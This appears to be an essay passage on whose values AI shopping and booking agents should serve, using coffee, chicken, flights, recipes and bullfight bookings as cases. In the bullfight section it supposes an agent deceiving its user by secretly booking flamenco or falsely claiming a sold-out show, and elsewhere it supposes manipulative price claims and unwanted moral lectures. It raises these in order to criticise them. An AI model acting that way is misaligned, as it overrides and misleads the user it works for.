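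When an assistant buys fair-trade coffee by default, the user no longer makes the ethical choice. This is a weak reason to reject a default that helps farmers, who have little reason to care who made the decision, but a better reason to let users set the default themselves. Someone who tells an agent to buy fair-trade coffee whenever it costs less than 10% more has made an ethical choice, much as someone who sets up a monthly donation has. They may even act on their values more reliably than they would in a supermarket after work.

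An agent that infers a user's values from past purchases gives the user less of a say, and the user may also resist it. Bartholomew describes a study in which people booking travel deliberately picked options that went against their stated preferences once they learned that their choices could be predicted.

Delegation can also make it easier to ignore a harm. Nils Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that about 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves for money. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting it a broad goal, such as maximizing profit, fewer than one in five remained honest. Asking an assistant for the cheapest T-shirt also sets a broad goal, and it lets a shopper benefit from low wages without choosing them, though buying a T-shirt is not the same as lying about dice.

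OpenAI's 2025 rules contain a practical remedy, though OpenAI designed it to prevent misunderstandings. Before an agent starts a complex task, it and the user agree on what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent planning a business trip to London lists its assumptions, such as non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before it books. The agent could also propose to take a lower-emission flight if the extra cost is under $10. The user would then decide once, before the agent spends any money. OpenAI also warns against asking users to confirm trivial steps, because they get into the habit of approving everything.

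### Chicken, a funeral, beef and bulls

The views about whose values should decide often recommend the same thing, even in cases that look difficult.

| Request | Follow the user's values | Give third parties weight | Disclose and let the user choose | Leave it to taxes and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest chicken, from a poor user | Cheapest chicken | Cheapest chicken, plus a cheap meatless option | Cheapest chicken, perhaps with a line on welfare | Cheapest legal chicken |
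| A flight to a funeral | Most suitable flight | The same, unless a greener one is equally good | The same, with emissions if asked | Most suitable flight |
| A beef recipe | Beef recipe | Beef recipe, plus a bean version | Beef recipe, perhaps with a line on emissions | Beef recipe |
| A bullfight, by name | Book it | Mention the bulls, then book it | Mention the bulls if the user may not know, then book it | Book it |
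| An authentic evening | Ask, or pick something the user is unlikely to regret | Flamenco | Describe the options and ask | Whichever legal show fits best |

A chicken from a higher-welfare farm can easily cost twice as much as the cheapest one, and for someone short of money the difference may be another meal. The bird's suffering is just as bad whoever buys it, but paying more is a much larger sacrifice for a poor buyer than for a rich one. A note about crowded sheds would make the poor buyer feel guilty without offering an option they can afford. The assistant could still suggest replacing half the chicken with lentils, which would save money and spare some birds. This is honest as long as the assistant would suggest it for the savings alone. It would be manipulative to give price as the reason for a suggestion that doesn't save money.

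Someone flying to a funeral has little choice about going, and reading about emissions could hurt while they are grieving. Even if an assistant gave full weight to the harm to strangers, it might still book the same flight. In Arunasalam and colleagues' flight task, for example, the greener flight's extra cost exceeded the German estimate of the damage it would avoid. If two flights matched on price, times and stops, the assistant could pick the greener one without comment.

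Before suggesting a substitute for beef in a recipe, an assistant has to decide which harm it is trying to reduce. Replacing beef with chicken usually cuts emissions, but it takes many more animals to produce the same amount of meat. Half a kilogram of beef is roughly 1/440 of a steer, while half a kilogram of chicken is about a third of a bird. A family that made the swap once a week would spare one steer every eight or nine years and eat about 17 more chickens a year. An assistant that recommended chicken as the ethical choice would be ignoring those birds. Beans reduce both emissions and the number of animals killed, so they are the safer suggestion.

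The right response also depends on how the user words the request. Someone who asks for a boeuf bourguignon recipe has already chosen the dish, so a lecture on methane or a tofu recipe would be unwelcome. Someone who asks what to cook tonight has left the choice open, so the assistant can include a good bean stew among its suggestions without having to justify it.

The same distinction matters most for the bullfight. A tourist who specifically asks for a bullfight has made a lawful choice and probably knows what happens to the bulls. If the conversation suggests that they don't, one factual sentence before booking is enough. An agent that secretly booked flamenco instead, or pretended that the bullfight had sold out, would deceive the person it works for.

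When a tourist asks an agent to book an authentic evening and doesn't specify a bullfight or flamenco, the agent has to choose. Anthropic's constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what someone has instructed it to do, which fits this case well. Wrongly booking the bullfight is also the worse mistake. A tourist who would have enjoyed a bullfight loses little by seeing flamenco and can still book a bullfight for another night, but one who hates cruelty to animals may end up watching a bull die without having knowingly bought a ticket for it.

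If the agent can ask, one short question is enough to choose between flamenco and the bullfight. If it can't, flamenco is the better booking unless the user or the travel company has given other instructions. The agent can mention that evening's bullfight in the confirmation so that a tourist who would have preferred it can change the booking.
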